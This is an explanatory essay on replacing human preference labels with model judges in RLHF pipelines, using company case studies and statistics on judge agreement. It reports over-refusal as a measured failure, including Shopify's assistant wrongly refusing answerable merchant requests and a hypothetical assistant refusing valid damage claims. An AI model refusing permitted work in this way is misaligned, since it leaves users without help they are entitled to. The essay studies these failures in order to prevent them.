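# Automating preference labels and dataset curation while keeping human oversight

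## What the labels do and where people stand in the process

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. After that it can continue a sentence, but when given a question it may answer, ramble or add more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. For qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact or whether a reply deals with the actual complaint, they rely largely on comparisons. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better, and this record is called a preference label.

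The standard method for using such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a scoring model to them. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher scores.

Many preference labels now come from a judge, a language model that labels, grades or filters outputs in place of a person. Models also do much of the dataset curation, which means choosing, filtering, correcting and weighting the examples. Reviewers are the people who still label outputs or check labels, whether they are crowd workers, support agents or specialists.

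### One conversation through the cycle

For example, an online shop might use an assistant to draft customer-support replies. A customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked base, attaches a photograph, and mentions leaving the box unopened for 34 days. The shop accepts returns for 30 days but replaces goods damaged in transit for up to 60. The assistant drafts two answers. Answer A offers a replacement, and Answer B apologises warmly and says that the returns window has closed. A support agent reads both and sends A.

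The system logs the message, the policy pages that the assistant looked up, both drafts and the agent's choice. If something isn't logged, no one can recover it later. For example, without the photograph, a later reader can't tell whether the lamp was broken.

The next step is to select which conversations to label. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 conversations a week and pays for labels on 500. A program picks the 500 at random or by some rule, such as choosing conversations where the customer wrote back angry. That rule would exclude the lamp conversation, because the customer went away content. Choosing how to select conversations is therefore a decision about what the assistant learns, though few people at the shop would call it that.

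If the program does pick the conversation, a reviewer or a judge compares the two drafts. A reviewer who knows the damage rule chooses A. A judge given only the general returns page may well choose B, which is courteous and agrees with the page. A filter then removes labels that look unreliable because they are duplicates, were made in two seconds, or contradict what the agent sent. Here the filter could remove a wrong label for B, but it could also remove a correct label for A because A conflicts with the returns page.

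The shop trains a new version on the labels that survive, then tests it on conversations kept out of training and with simulated users, which are language models that play the customer. A simulated customer with a cracked lamp on day 34 would expose the fault, but only if someone had thought to write that scenario. Finally, a person or an automatic rule decides whether the new version replaces the old one. If it does, its conversations become next week's log and the cycle starts again. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly this cycle in use at Airbnb.

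### How a label becomes a score

Training needs numbers, and a preference label is only a choice. The usual bridge is a reward model, a model trained on preference labels to give an answer a score. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

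Suppose the reward model currently gives the replacement offer a score of 1.8 and the polite refusal 0.6. The difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that a reviewer will choose the replacement offer about 77 times in 100. Scores of 101.8 and 100.6 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference. A single reward score therefore has no absolute meaning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate each player's chance of winning.

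Training changes the scores to make the labels more probable. The penalty for each label is −ln of the probability the model gave to the labelled choice, so the penalty here is 0.26 for a label favouring A and 1.46 for one favouring B. Each label also pushes on the score gap, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the other choice. A label for A pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.23, and a label for B pushes it narrower with a strength of 0.77. If A is the correct choice, a wrong label therefore pushes more than three times as hard as a correct one.

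Over many labels, random errors shrink the preference that training learns, but systematic errors can reverse it. If careful reviewers choose A in 90 of 100 such comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. If someone flips one label in five at random, A wins only 74 times and the gap shrinks to about 1.0, but A still comes out ahead. If a judge without the damage rule replaces the reviewers and chooses A only 30 times, the gap becomes ln(30/70), or about −0.85. Training then teaches the assistant to refuse, and more labels from the same judge would make the estimate of the gap more precise without correcting the error.

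Christiano and colleagues allowed for random errors by assuming a 10% chance that a person picks an answer at random. A constant like this can't correct systematic errors. Direct preference optimisation doesn't correct them either. It skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the labels themselves, but the same labels still determine which answer the assistant learns to favour.

### Four jobs for people

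"A human in the loop" can mean any of four jobs. The first is writing the policy, which at the shop includes the damage rule and the promises the assistant must never make. The second is labelling, and the third is checking labels by judging a sample of them afresh. The fourth is approving a release, which only counts as a job if the person doing it can refuse.

Labelling may be the most influential of these jobs, although it looks like the humblest. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says annotators hold "enormous power" over how an AI behaves, because their preferences change the model's outputs. Labelling is also the job that companies most want to automate, because it is the most repetitive.

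Suppose the shop gives the labeling to a model judge and moves from 500 labels a week to all 10,000 conversations. The judge still needs a policy to apply. If the returns page omits the damage rule, the judge will repeat the omission twenty times as often, and the shop will find out only if a person checks some of the labels.

If the shop also automates the checking with a second judge, both models could read the same returns page and choose B, and the dashboard would show perfect agreement on a wrong label. A useful check needs information that the first judge lacked, such as a support agent's experience with broken lamps.

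Automatic release usually replaces the old version when the new one's test score is higher by at least a set margin, such as one point. People choose the test and the margin. If the same judge labeled both the training data and the test conversations, a version that turns away customers with cracked lamps scores higher and goes live.

Oversight can also have gaps when people label the data or approve releases. A shop could pay people for every label but release the model automatically once it passes a threshold, so that no one has looked at the model those labels produced. Or a manager might approve each version after seeing only one average score, with little time to look further. Timing also matters, because a checker who finds the lamp error after the new version has gone live can improve the next one, but customers are already getting refusals.

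### From human comparisons to written principles

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and said which showed the better behaviour. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this work was enough for most of the tasks, and the feedback covered less than 1% of what the software did. A program chose many of the pairs by how much the predictions of several reward models differed. This method made the results worse in some tasks. The researchers left out any pair that a contractor could not compare.

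By 2022 a typical language model project used tens of thousands of human preference labels, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The team, at the AI company Anthropic, tried to do without human labels for harmlessness. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain English. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it, and the team trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the better one under a principle, and the team used those picks to train the reward model. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

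Bai and colleagues argued that this made the goals of training easier to inspect, because people can read ten principles but can't read and summarize tens of thousands of labels. That is a real gain, but reading the principles doesn't show how the model applies them. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this limit, warning that the method further automates decisions and quite possibly obscures them. They also admitted that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the selection.

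*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares Lambert's title, writes the switch to AI labels as replacing P_human(A preferred to B) with P_AI(A preferred to B). The substitution is easy because everything after it can run as before, but it changes what the labels are evidence of. When people supply the labels, one can at least ask who they were and whether they resemble the users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that preferences from an AI judge no longer trace back to a sample of people, only to whatever does the labelling.

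Price drove the change at least as much as transparency did. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that on a summary comparison task, an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67, or $600 against $6,700 for 10,000 labels. The estimate uses crowd-work rates and leaves out the cost of training the annotators and setting up the judge. A specialist who earns $100 an hour and needs three minutes per comparison costs $5 a label, or $50,000 for 10,000 labels.

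### How things stand in 2026

The ten principles have grown into long public documents. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it at several stages of training. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* explains that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, and that those rankings can be used to train later versions of Claude. So Claude does at least part of the labelling. Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote most of the constitution, and several Claude models contributed to the text.

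Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that training is still far from perfect and that any given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, so people must be able to find and correct these flaws. The same caution should apply to the model that ranks the answers as to the one that talks to customers.

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which it trains its models to follow and tests them against. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final text. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), people would still need to write it even if models were more capable, because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs between values to make.

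*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that divide the work between models and people. Models helped write 596 test prompts, covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, and the rubrics, which are short grading criteria. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt. GPT-5 Thinking scores every response five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. To check the rubrics, people labelled made-up responses as compliant or not and compared their labels with the model's verdicts. Where the two differed, researchers looked for the fault in the rubric, the grader or the human label. A disagreement alone does not show whether the person or the grader is wrong.

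*AI时代，数据标注员“仅会点鼠标”不够用了* (母, 2026) reports an estimate by the head of a labelling company in the Chinese province of Jiangsu that automation replaces about 85% of manual work in mature fields such as driving and factory inspection. A worker now spends one minute on an image that once took five, because a machine draws the boxes first and the worker corrects them. Error rates remain high for ambiguous scenes, ethical judgments and specialist detail. The labelling trade has split, and monthly pay ranges from 2,000 to 50,000 yuan. The 85% is an executive's estimate and concerns tasks like drawing boxes around cars more than choosing between answers, so it is weak evidence of how many preference labels a judge could take over.

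At the better-paid end of the trade, professionals write the criteria. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each.

The journalist Josh Dzieza described the work in a feature for *New York Magazine* and The Verge, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A former content marketer whom Dzieza calls Katya joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then wrote a rubric listing in detail what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya whose model the project was for or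 what purpose it served, and a supervisor soon announced that it had been cancelled. These workers have more influence than earlier annotators who drew boxes around objects in images, since one rubric can determine thousands of automatic grades, but they can't see the resulting model or stop it.

Zhao and colleagues end their paper hoping to automate curation and preference labelling "where appropriate", while preserving human oversight for safety, policy adherence and domain nuance. This is hard to disagree with, mostly because it leaves open the difficult question of when automation is appropriate. Human oversight here means that people can see what a pipeline does, correct it and stop it, and that there is evidence they do so when needed. Katya's rubric and the manager's Friday signature do not meet that standard. The shop would need separate answers for returns, billing disputes, and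 the customer who writes in about a lamp and mentions wanting to die. For each, it would have to determine which labels a judge can supply, how much worse the resulting assistant is than one trained on careful human labels, and what people must still do, early enough to change the release, for the result to count as overseen.

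## Building an automated labeller from human labels

Suppose the shop wants to use human labels to build a judge that labels its returns conversations. This usually takes five steps. Someone turns the policy into categories that don't overlap, collects a gold set (a small set of carefully checked human labels), shows the judge some of those labels as examples, combines several judges, and sets a rule for items on which the judges disagree.

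Three companies have described such pipelines, each dividing the work between people and models differently. At Airbnb, support agents made the labels and a model filtered them. Shopify, which sells software to online shops, started with about 1,200 human labels and had four models process the rest of its training data, according to a 2026 engineering post. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skywork-Reward-V2* how a small team at Skywork AI labelled pairs of answers for about nine months, after which models sorted tens of millions more pairs without people.

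### Categories that don't overlap

Turning a policy document into a labelling scheme requires categories that don't overlap. If the shop's categories were "breaks policy" and "unhelpful", the refusal to replace the cracked lamp would fit both, and two careful reviewers could label it differently even if they agreed completely about the reply.

Shopify developed its categories after a failure in its assistant, Sidekick. Part of Sidekick turns a merchant's plain-English request into a query that selects a group of customers. Shopify had trained this part on tens of thousands of logged queries, but only included queries that had passed evaluation, so the training data contained no refusals. Shopify doesn't record customers' occupations, but when a merchant asked for customers who were doctors, the model wrote a query anyway. The query matched nobody, and the merchant could easily conclude that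 none of the customers were doctors.

Shopify then defined four categories. The assistant may need to fetch more context before it can answer, the request may need a feature that doesn't exist, it may belong to another part of the assistant, or it may be too vague to answer without asking the merchant. Keeping these apart is useful because each needs a different next step. Asking the questions in a fixed order also helps. Shopify's pipeline separates ambiguous requests first, then impossible ones, and then checks whether the answer to a solvable request was right. The shop could similarly ask whether the log contains enough to judge the reply, then whether any policy covers the case, and then whether the reply follows that policy.

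A short trial reveals many of the gaps in the guidelines before the main labelling begins. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes one in which annotators label about 50 items, raise anything the guidelines leave unclear and wait for revised rules. Five people then label each item independently.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether judges could find and fix unclear rules themselves, using five judges from three providers. Han and Kim located the clauses on which the judges differed most and had a model rewrite them. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in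 advance. At the shop, judges might split over whether "damaged in transit" covers a box that stayed shut for 34 days. A model could rewrite the clause to include or exclude such a box, and the judges would then agree, but someone with authority over returns has to decide which is right.

### Collecting the gold set

Airbnb used to have annotators label logged and simulated conversations offline, in spreadsheets and a labelling tool, and updating its models took three months. Zhao and colleagues describe a pilot in which 40 agents labelled cases while serving customers in the United States, over a messaging channel where replies were due within hours. Each agent labelled about 11 cases a day, and together they labelled more than 5,000 in total.

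The agents recorded four things: which of two drafts was better and by how much, whether they would use it and why, whether the help articles the system had looked up were relevant, and what knowledge was missing. An agent who knew about the damage rule would use the last annotation to report that the system hadn't found it.

Agreement was higher than for the offline labels, rising from 0.635 to 0.832 for preferences, from 0.721 to 0.775 for adoption, and from 0.436 to 0.923 for the relevance of articles. The score measures how rarely a label conflicts with what the agent told the customer, as judged by experts and a model. It therefore tests consistency, and an agent who misunderstands the damage rule, prefers the polite refusal and sends it would still score perfectly.

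Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents had to label during the conversation. Over about 2,000 cases, labelling straight away helped only with missing knowledge, where agreement was 76.5%, compared with 63.9% for labels made afterwards. They therefore suggest recording missing knowledge at once, where deadlines allow, and leaving the rest until after the reply. Delay otherwise made little difference, which suggests that most of the improvement over offline labelling came from the tool and from having agents label the cases they had handled. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why preference agreement in this experiment was only about 67% under both timings, well below the pilot's 83%.

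Excluding extreme values, the average times for the four annotations add up to about ten minutes a case, or nearly two hours a day at 11 cases. But Zhao and colleagues report that the agents who labelled were about as productive as those who didn't, so some of the recorded time was presumably spent waiting or on other work.

Skywork's annotators followed a stricter procedure. For each pair of answers, they received a model-written note on what a good answer needed. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 100,000 over nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 each.

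The choice of items also matters. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes two experts rechecking 234 database queries, most of which a judge had flagged as wrong. The judge had flagged 148 of them by mistake. A set like this is very useful for learning how a judge fails, but 148 out of 234 isn't the judge's error rate, because the experts sought out suspect cases. They also checked 200 randomly drawn items. The shop's gold set needs both suspect and random items, with each marked as one or the other.

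### Showing the judge examples

Written rules often don't specify exactly where people draw a line, but labelled examples can show it. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports that, in grading search results for relevance, sixteen human labels per topic raised agreement with people by 0.10 to 0.17, on the same scale as before. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The choice of passages mattered more than the number. Labels for the three passages that a keyword search ranked highest changed agreement by at most 0.031. For the shop, this suggests that a lamp returned on day 34 is a better example than several returns on day 3.

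Gains elsewhere are smaller. In *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), 20 examples raised three models' accuracy by three to four percentage points. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) found a gain of one to two points when the judge scored each item once, and essentially none when the researchers combined eight scores from the same judge. Combining the scores had already raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. Examples can also make a judge worse on some criteria. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) tested five examples per criterion on four small models. Three improved by 5 to 12 points. The fourth gained 44 points on one criterion and lost 30 on another, and its overall score barely changed. The test had only 44 cases, but the result is reason enough to check the effect of examples on each category separately.

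Liu and colleagues pick fresh examples for every item. They call the human labels gold and the model-made labels silver. They train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people chose. For each gold pair, the pipeline fetches k similar pairs from an unlabelled pool:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

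For the lamp, the reward model gave the replacement offer a probability of 0.77. If people also chose the replacement, k is 8 × 0.23 = 1.84, so the pipeline fetches two similar pairs. If the reward model had given it only 0.3, the pipeline would fetch eight. Several models then label the new pairs, and the prompt for each includes up to eight similar pairs that people have already labelled. The team ran this cycle eight times, so new labels kept going to the kinds of cases the reward model got wrong.

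### Several judges, and what to do when they disagree

Shopify required its four judges to agree on both the label and the reasoning before it accepted a change. It preferred to miss some valid refusals rather than mislabel a legitimate request as impossible.

This gives less protection if the judges make the same mistakes. Each of Shopify's judges matched the human labels nearly 90% of the time. Suppose each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. All four are then right on 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of items and all wrong on one in 10,000. The pipeline drops the remaining third, where the judges disagree. If they always err together, the pipeline drops nothing and 10% of the accepted labels are wrong.

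Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In Kohli's study, nine models from seven developers had an average correlation of 0.391 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Four judges with the same correlation would be worth about 1.8. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items. Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people, so this error rate would probably be lower on clearer questions. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since each of the three most correlated pairs came from two different companies. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, but identifying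 that judge requires human labels.

When judges disagree, the pipeline can drop the item, take a majority vote or ask a person. Dropping items takes little effort, but it can remove the cases the model most needs. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 20,000 pairs, each matching an accounting rule with a passage from a company's accounts. The models were unanimous on 55.8% of the pairs, and people labelled nearly all the rest. Verdicts that the passage satisfied the rule were rare, with 547 among the unanimous labels and about 910 among the human ones. Dropping the disputed pairs would have removed more than 60% of these examples. Majority voting did worse on the disputed pairs than the best single model.

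Asking people to settle disagreements takes more time. If the shop's three judges disagreed as much as Akasukpe and colleagues found, they would leave about 4,400 of the 10,000 weekly conversations for reviewers who have time for 500. The policy may also need attention. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models disagreed with one another most on the texts that had divided human annotators, which suggests that the texts or the rules were unclear. If the judges keep disagreeing about boxes opened late, the shop will save more time by clarifying the rule than by settling each case.

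Shopify says a person should decide when four judges can't agree, but the pipeline described in its post filtered those examples out. Airbnb's retrieval model, which finds help articles, performed best when trained on both labels that reviewers had confirmed and labels they had disputed, but the model that ranks the articles did best on confirmed labels alone.

### What the labels did for the trained models

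Zhao and colleagues compared Airbnb's original system with versions trained on the offline labels and on the labels agents made at work.

| Measure | Original | Offline labels | Agents' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 articles that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources a person would cite | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
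| Correct responses | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The paper's headline gains of 11.7% and 14.8% in retrieval and 8.4% in helpfulness come from comparing the last column with the first. The offline labels had already produced 40% to 70% of each gain. The test cases also came from the agents' labelling, which may favour the model trained on it. Still, people preferred the new system's replies 60% of the time and the original's 33%, and agents used the new system's drafts 4.5% more often.

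A good part of the improvement depended on the filter, a judge model that removed labels when the reply didn't follow its instructions or the label conflicted with what the agent did. It removed 14.3% of the examples for retrieval and ranking and 34.5% of those for writing replies. Filtering raised the share of relevant articles found from 0.670 to 0.708 and the citation score from 0.112 to 0.131. Without it, both scores were the same as those from the offline labels, so on these two measures the agents' labels were no better until a model had filtered them. Filtering didn't significantly change helpfulness, correctness or the precision of the top eight articles. The judge was not allowed to write missing-knowledge labels, because these depend on knowing how the work is done in practice.

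When the team trained only on clear preferences, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only the preferred drafts that agents had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score was 0.137. Agents may like a reply for its tone, but they probably check its substance more carefully before sending it.

Zhao and colleagues hope to automate labelling more fully by using simulations and judges. They also propose making annotation optional, with "skip" as the default, and asking agents mainly about uncertain or disputed cases. The pilot tested none of these ideas. It was also short, used only English and involved only 40 agents, who might tire of labelling over a longer period.

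At Shopify, the score for customer queries rose from 0.619 to 0.798, but much of the gain came from having any examples of refusals to train on. Merging the human labels with the logs, without resolving their contradictions, gave 0.762, so the judges' clean-up added 0.036. In manual checks, the new model correctly refused 86.3% of impossible requests and wrongly refused 4.6% of those it could have answered. If 50 of every 1,000 requests were impossible, the model would refuse about 43 of them and about 44 of the other 950, so about half of its refusals would be mistakes. Toloka, which supplied the human labels, later reported that unnecessary refusals were one of the two main causes of poor answers in Sidekick.

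Skywork's experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the human labels. Liu and colleagues started from a reward model trained on a small set of pairs and added more pairs, filtered in different ways. The average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when models did the filtering alone and by 2.3 points when people did it. Showing the models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points over plain model labelling.

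In a further comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. With the model-written notes they improved it by 1.1 points, and with the full procedure, which included search engines and models to consult, by 3.2 points. People helped most when they had good instructions and could look things up, so a company that replaces its models with hurried reviewers shouldn't expect the same benefit.

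The gap grew over the eight rounds. With human guidance the reward model reached 79.0, against 74.2 when models filtered the same data without it. When the pipeline also reversed labels it had marked as wrong, the scores were 83.0 with guidance and 74.5 without. Today's judges may well need less help, since the judges here included models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time at scale. Even at that time, all the judges combined beat the team's best reward model on two benchmarks of objective correctness, though they lost on the other five, most of which involve more subjective preferences.

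The second stage kept existing labels that matched the reward model's predictions, and judges prompted with human-labelled examples relabelled the rest. Labels also had to match the predictions of a separate reward model trained only on human-verified labels. People who checked random samples agreed with 86% of the labels the pipeline had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When two older reward models were used as the filter, people agreed with 71% and 60%, respectively.

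For planning, Liu and colleagues assume that a human label costs $0.50, a silver label $0.05 and an automatic check $0.01. At those prices, $50,000 would buy a mix of 50,000 human labels, 300,000 silver labels and a million automatic checks. People would label less than 4% of the items, but their labels would account for half the budget.

### If the first labels are wrong

Suppose that everyone who made the first labels believed the 30-day limit also applied to damaged goods.

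In Airbnb's pipeline, the agent would prefer the refusal, send it and mark the general returns page as relevant. The label would match the action, so it would pass the consistency check. The filter could flag the label if the system had fetched the damage rule, but when agents mark that rule irrelevant, their labels also train the system to stop fetching it. The best protection is that many people keep adding new labels, and even one agent who knows the rule can report it missing.

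In Shopify's pipeline, the same mistake would enter the prompts of all four judges and could lead them to agree on a wrong label. Comparing the judges with the original labels wouldn't expose the error, since those labels are the standard. Shopify warns that judges inherit any errors in the seed labels. But one person could reread all 1,200 labels in a working week, at two minutes each.

Shopify has since added a check that could catch such a mistake. According to Toloka, its annotators now label without seeing the judge's verdict, and Shopify staff review a sample every week and trace each disagreement to its cause. The rest of the loop relies on the judge. In *Model Optimization Flywheel*, a July 2026 talk, McNamara, Mazza-Anthony and Sun explain that stronger models repair low-scoring conversations, which then go back into training. If the judge gives a wrongful refusal a high score, that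 conversation never reaches the repair step.

Skywork's pipeline would spread the mistake furthest, because it uses gold labels to select the best reward model, give the judges examples and train the model that checks everything else. The retrieval rule makes the problem worse. The pipeline fetches only one similar pair for a correct gold label that the reward model predicts with 90% confidence. When a gold label is wrong and the reward model is right, the pipeline treats the disagreement as the reward model's error and fetches eight. The judges may then see the wrong label as an example when they label those eight pairs. A mistake in the guidelines would affect every stage, and the second stage could reverse thousands of correct labels without human review. Public benchmarks might reveal a general decline in quality, but none of them includes the shop's rule about broken lamps.

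## Testing whether a judge can replace human labels

Suppose the shop's reviewers check 1,000 replies against company policy and find that 950 comply. A judge that passes every reply agrees with them 95% of the time but misses all 50 violations. Its agreement is high only because most replies comply, so a useful statistic has to correct for the agreement two raters would reach by chance.

Cohen's kappa does this for two raters who sort items into categories:

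κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own overall pass rate but passed items at random. The judge passes everything and the reviewers pass 95%, so p_e is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95, and kappa is 0. A judge that catches 40 of the 50 violations and wrongly flags 30 good replies would agree with the reviewers on 96% of items, only one point more, but its p_e would be 0.887 and its kappa 0.65.

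Krippendorff's alpha divides the raters' observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, and subtracts the result from 1. It works with more than two raters and when some raters skip items. On an ordered scale, it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Neither statistic gives extra weight to disagreement about a reply that ignores a suicide threat, so rare severe errors need separate checks.

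An agreement figure can also mislead because of the items it leaves out. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, some from early 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 expert-labeled comparisons between chatbot answers. The judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figure also excludes pairs that experts called ties, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. Anyone who quotes the 85% figure should say how ties were handled.

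Results on one benchmark also transfer poorly to another. On JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, the same judges' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A public ranking is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will apply the shop's returns policy, so the shop needs to test the judge on its own gold set.

### Comparing the judge with a person

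A judge that reaches a kappa of 0.5 on the gold set would be impressive if the shop's own agents only reach 0.45 with one another, but poor if they reach 0.9. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a pass-or-fail test, which needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test holds out one annotator at a time. For each item, it counts how many of the remaining annotators agree with the judge and how many agree with the held-out annotator. Whichever of the two has more agreement scores a point, and both score if they tie. The judge beats the held-out annotator if its average score is significantly higher than the annotator's average score minus a margin. The judge passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests at once.

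The margin reflects how much more human labels cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose that, across 100 conversations, the judge matches the other agents better than the held-out agent does in 12, worse in 18 and equally well in 70. The judge scores 0.82 and the held-out agent 0.88. The judge wins with the margin for experts but not with the margin for crowd workers. The test is therefore most lenient where human labels cost most, which is a questionable choice if a company hired experts because mistakes are expensive.

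Calderon and colleagues tested six models of the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets, and at least one model passed with some prompt on nine of them. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference labelling. The MT-Bench sample was small, at 120 items with about two expert labels each. Results also varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features involving colour, but the models struggled with shape. So the shop should test separately whether a judge can assess tone and whether it can apply the damage rule.

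### Swapping one label at a time

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label the whole test set. Airbnb's pilot couldn't have used it without extra labelling, because each support agent labelled their own cases. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who made them.

A program draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the judge's and calculates alpha again. It then repeats the whole procedure several hundred times. If R_h is the agreement among people and R_m the agreement after the swap, the judge passes when R_m − R_h + ε is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions. The margin is

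ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

Here k is the number of labels per item, and k_c is the number for which the researchers set c. The ratio adjusts for k because replacing one label in ten changes agreement less than replacing one in three. With three labels per item and the recommended c of 0.1, the margin is a tenth of the disagreement among people. If the shop's agents have an alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.04, which allows agreement to fall to 0.56. If their alpha is 0.90, the margin allows a fall only to 0.89.

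In simulations with 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better judges. On real data, judges that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 100 to pass. For the shop, 100 items with three labels each means 300 labels, or $1,500 at the specialist rate of $5 a label.

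Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings (35%), or 95 (47%) when each judge used its best prompt. The task mattered more than the prompt. Every judge passed at guessing the star rating of restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was or how severe hate speech was. The 95 is probably slightly too high, because each judge had up to five attempts on the same items. To avoid this, a company should choose its prompt on one part of the gold set and run the test on another.

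One of the datasets contains photographs with known correct labels, so it can be used to check whether accurate judges pass the test. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Passing the test means less when people barely agree with one another. In simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated images, web pages, speech or video. A company whose labellers agree this little should clarify its guidelines before it tests any judge.

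The test also cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators, such as a mistaken belief that the 30-day limit covers broken lamps.

### Passing overall and failing a minority

A judge can also raise agreement by always giving the majority's label. Suppose eight of ten reviewers think that a jokey reply to a complaint is friendly, and two think it is rude. A judge that always gives the majority's label agrees with a randomly chosen reviewer 80% of the time, while two randomly chosen reviewers agree only 64% of the time. Swapping in the judge therefore improves the panel's agreement, although its label is wrong for the same two reviewers on every such reply.

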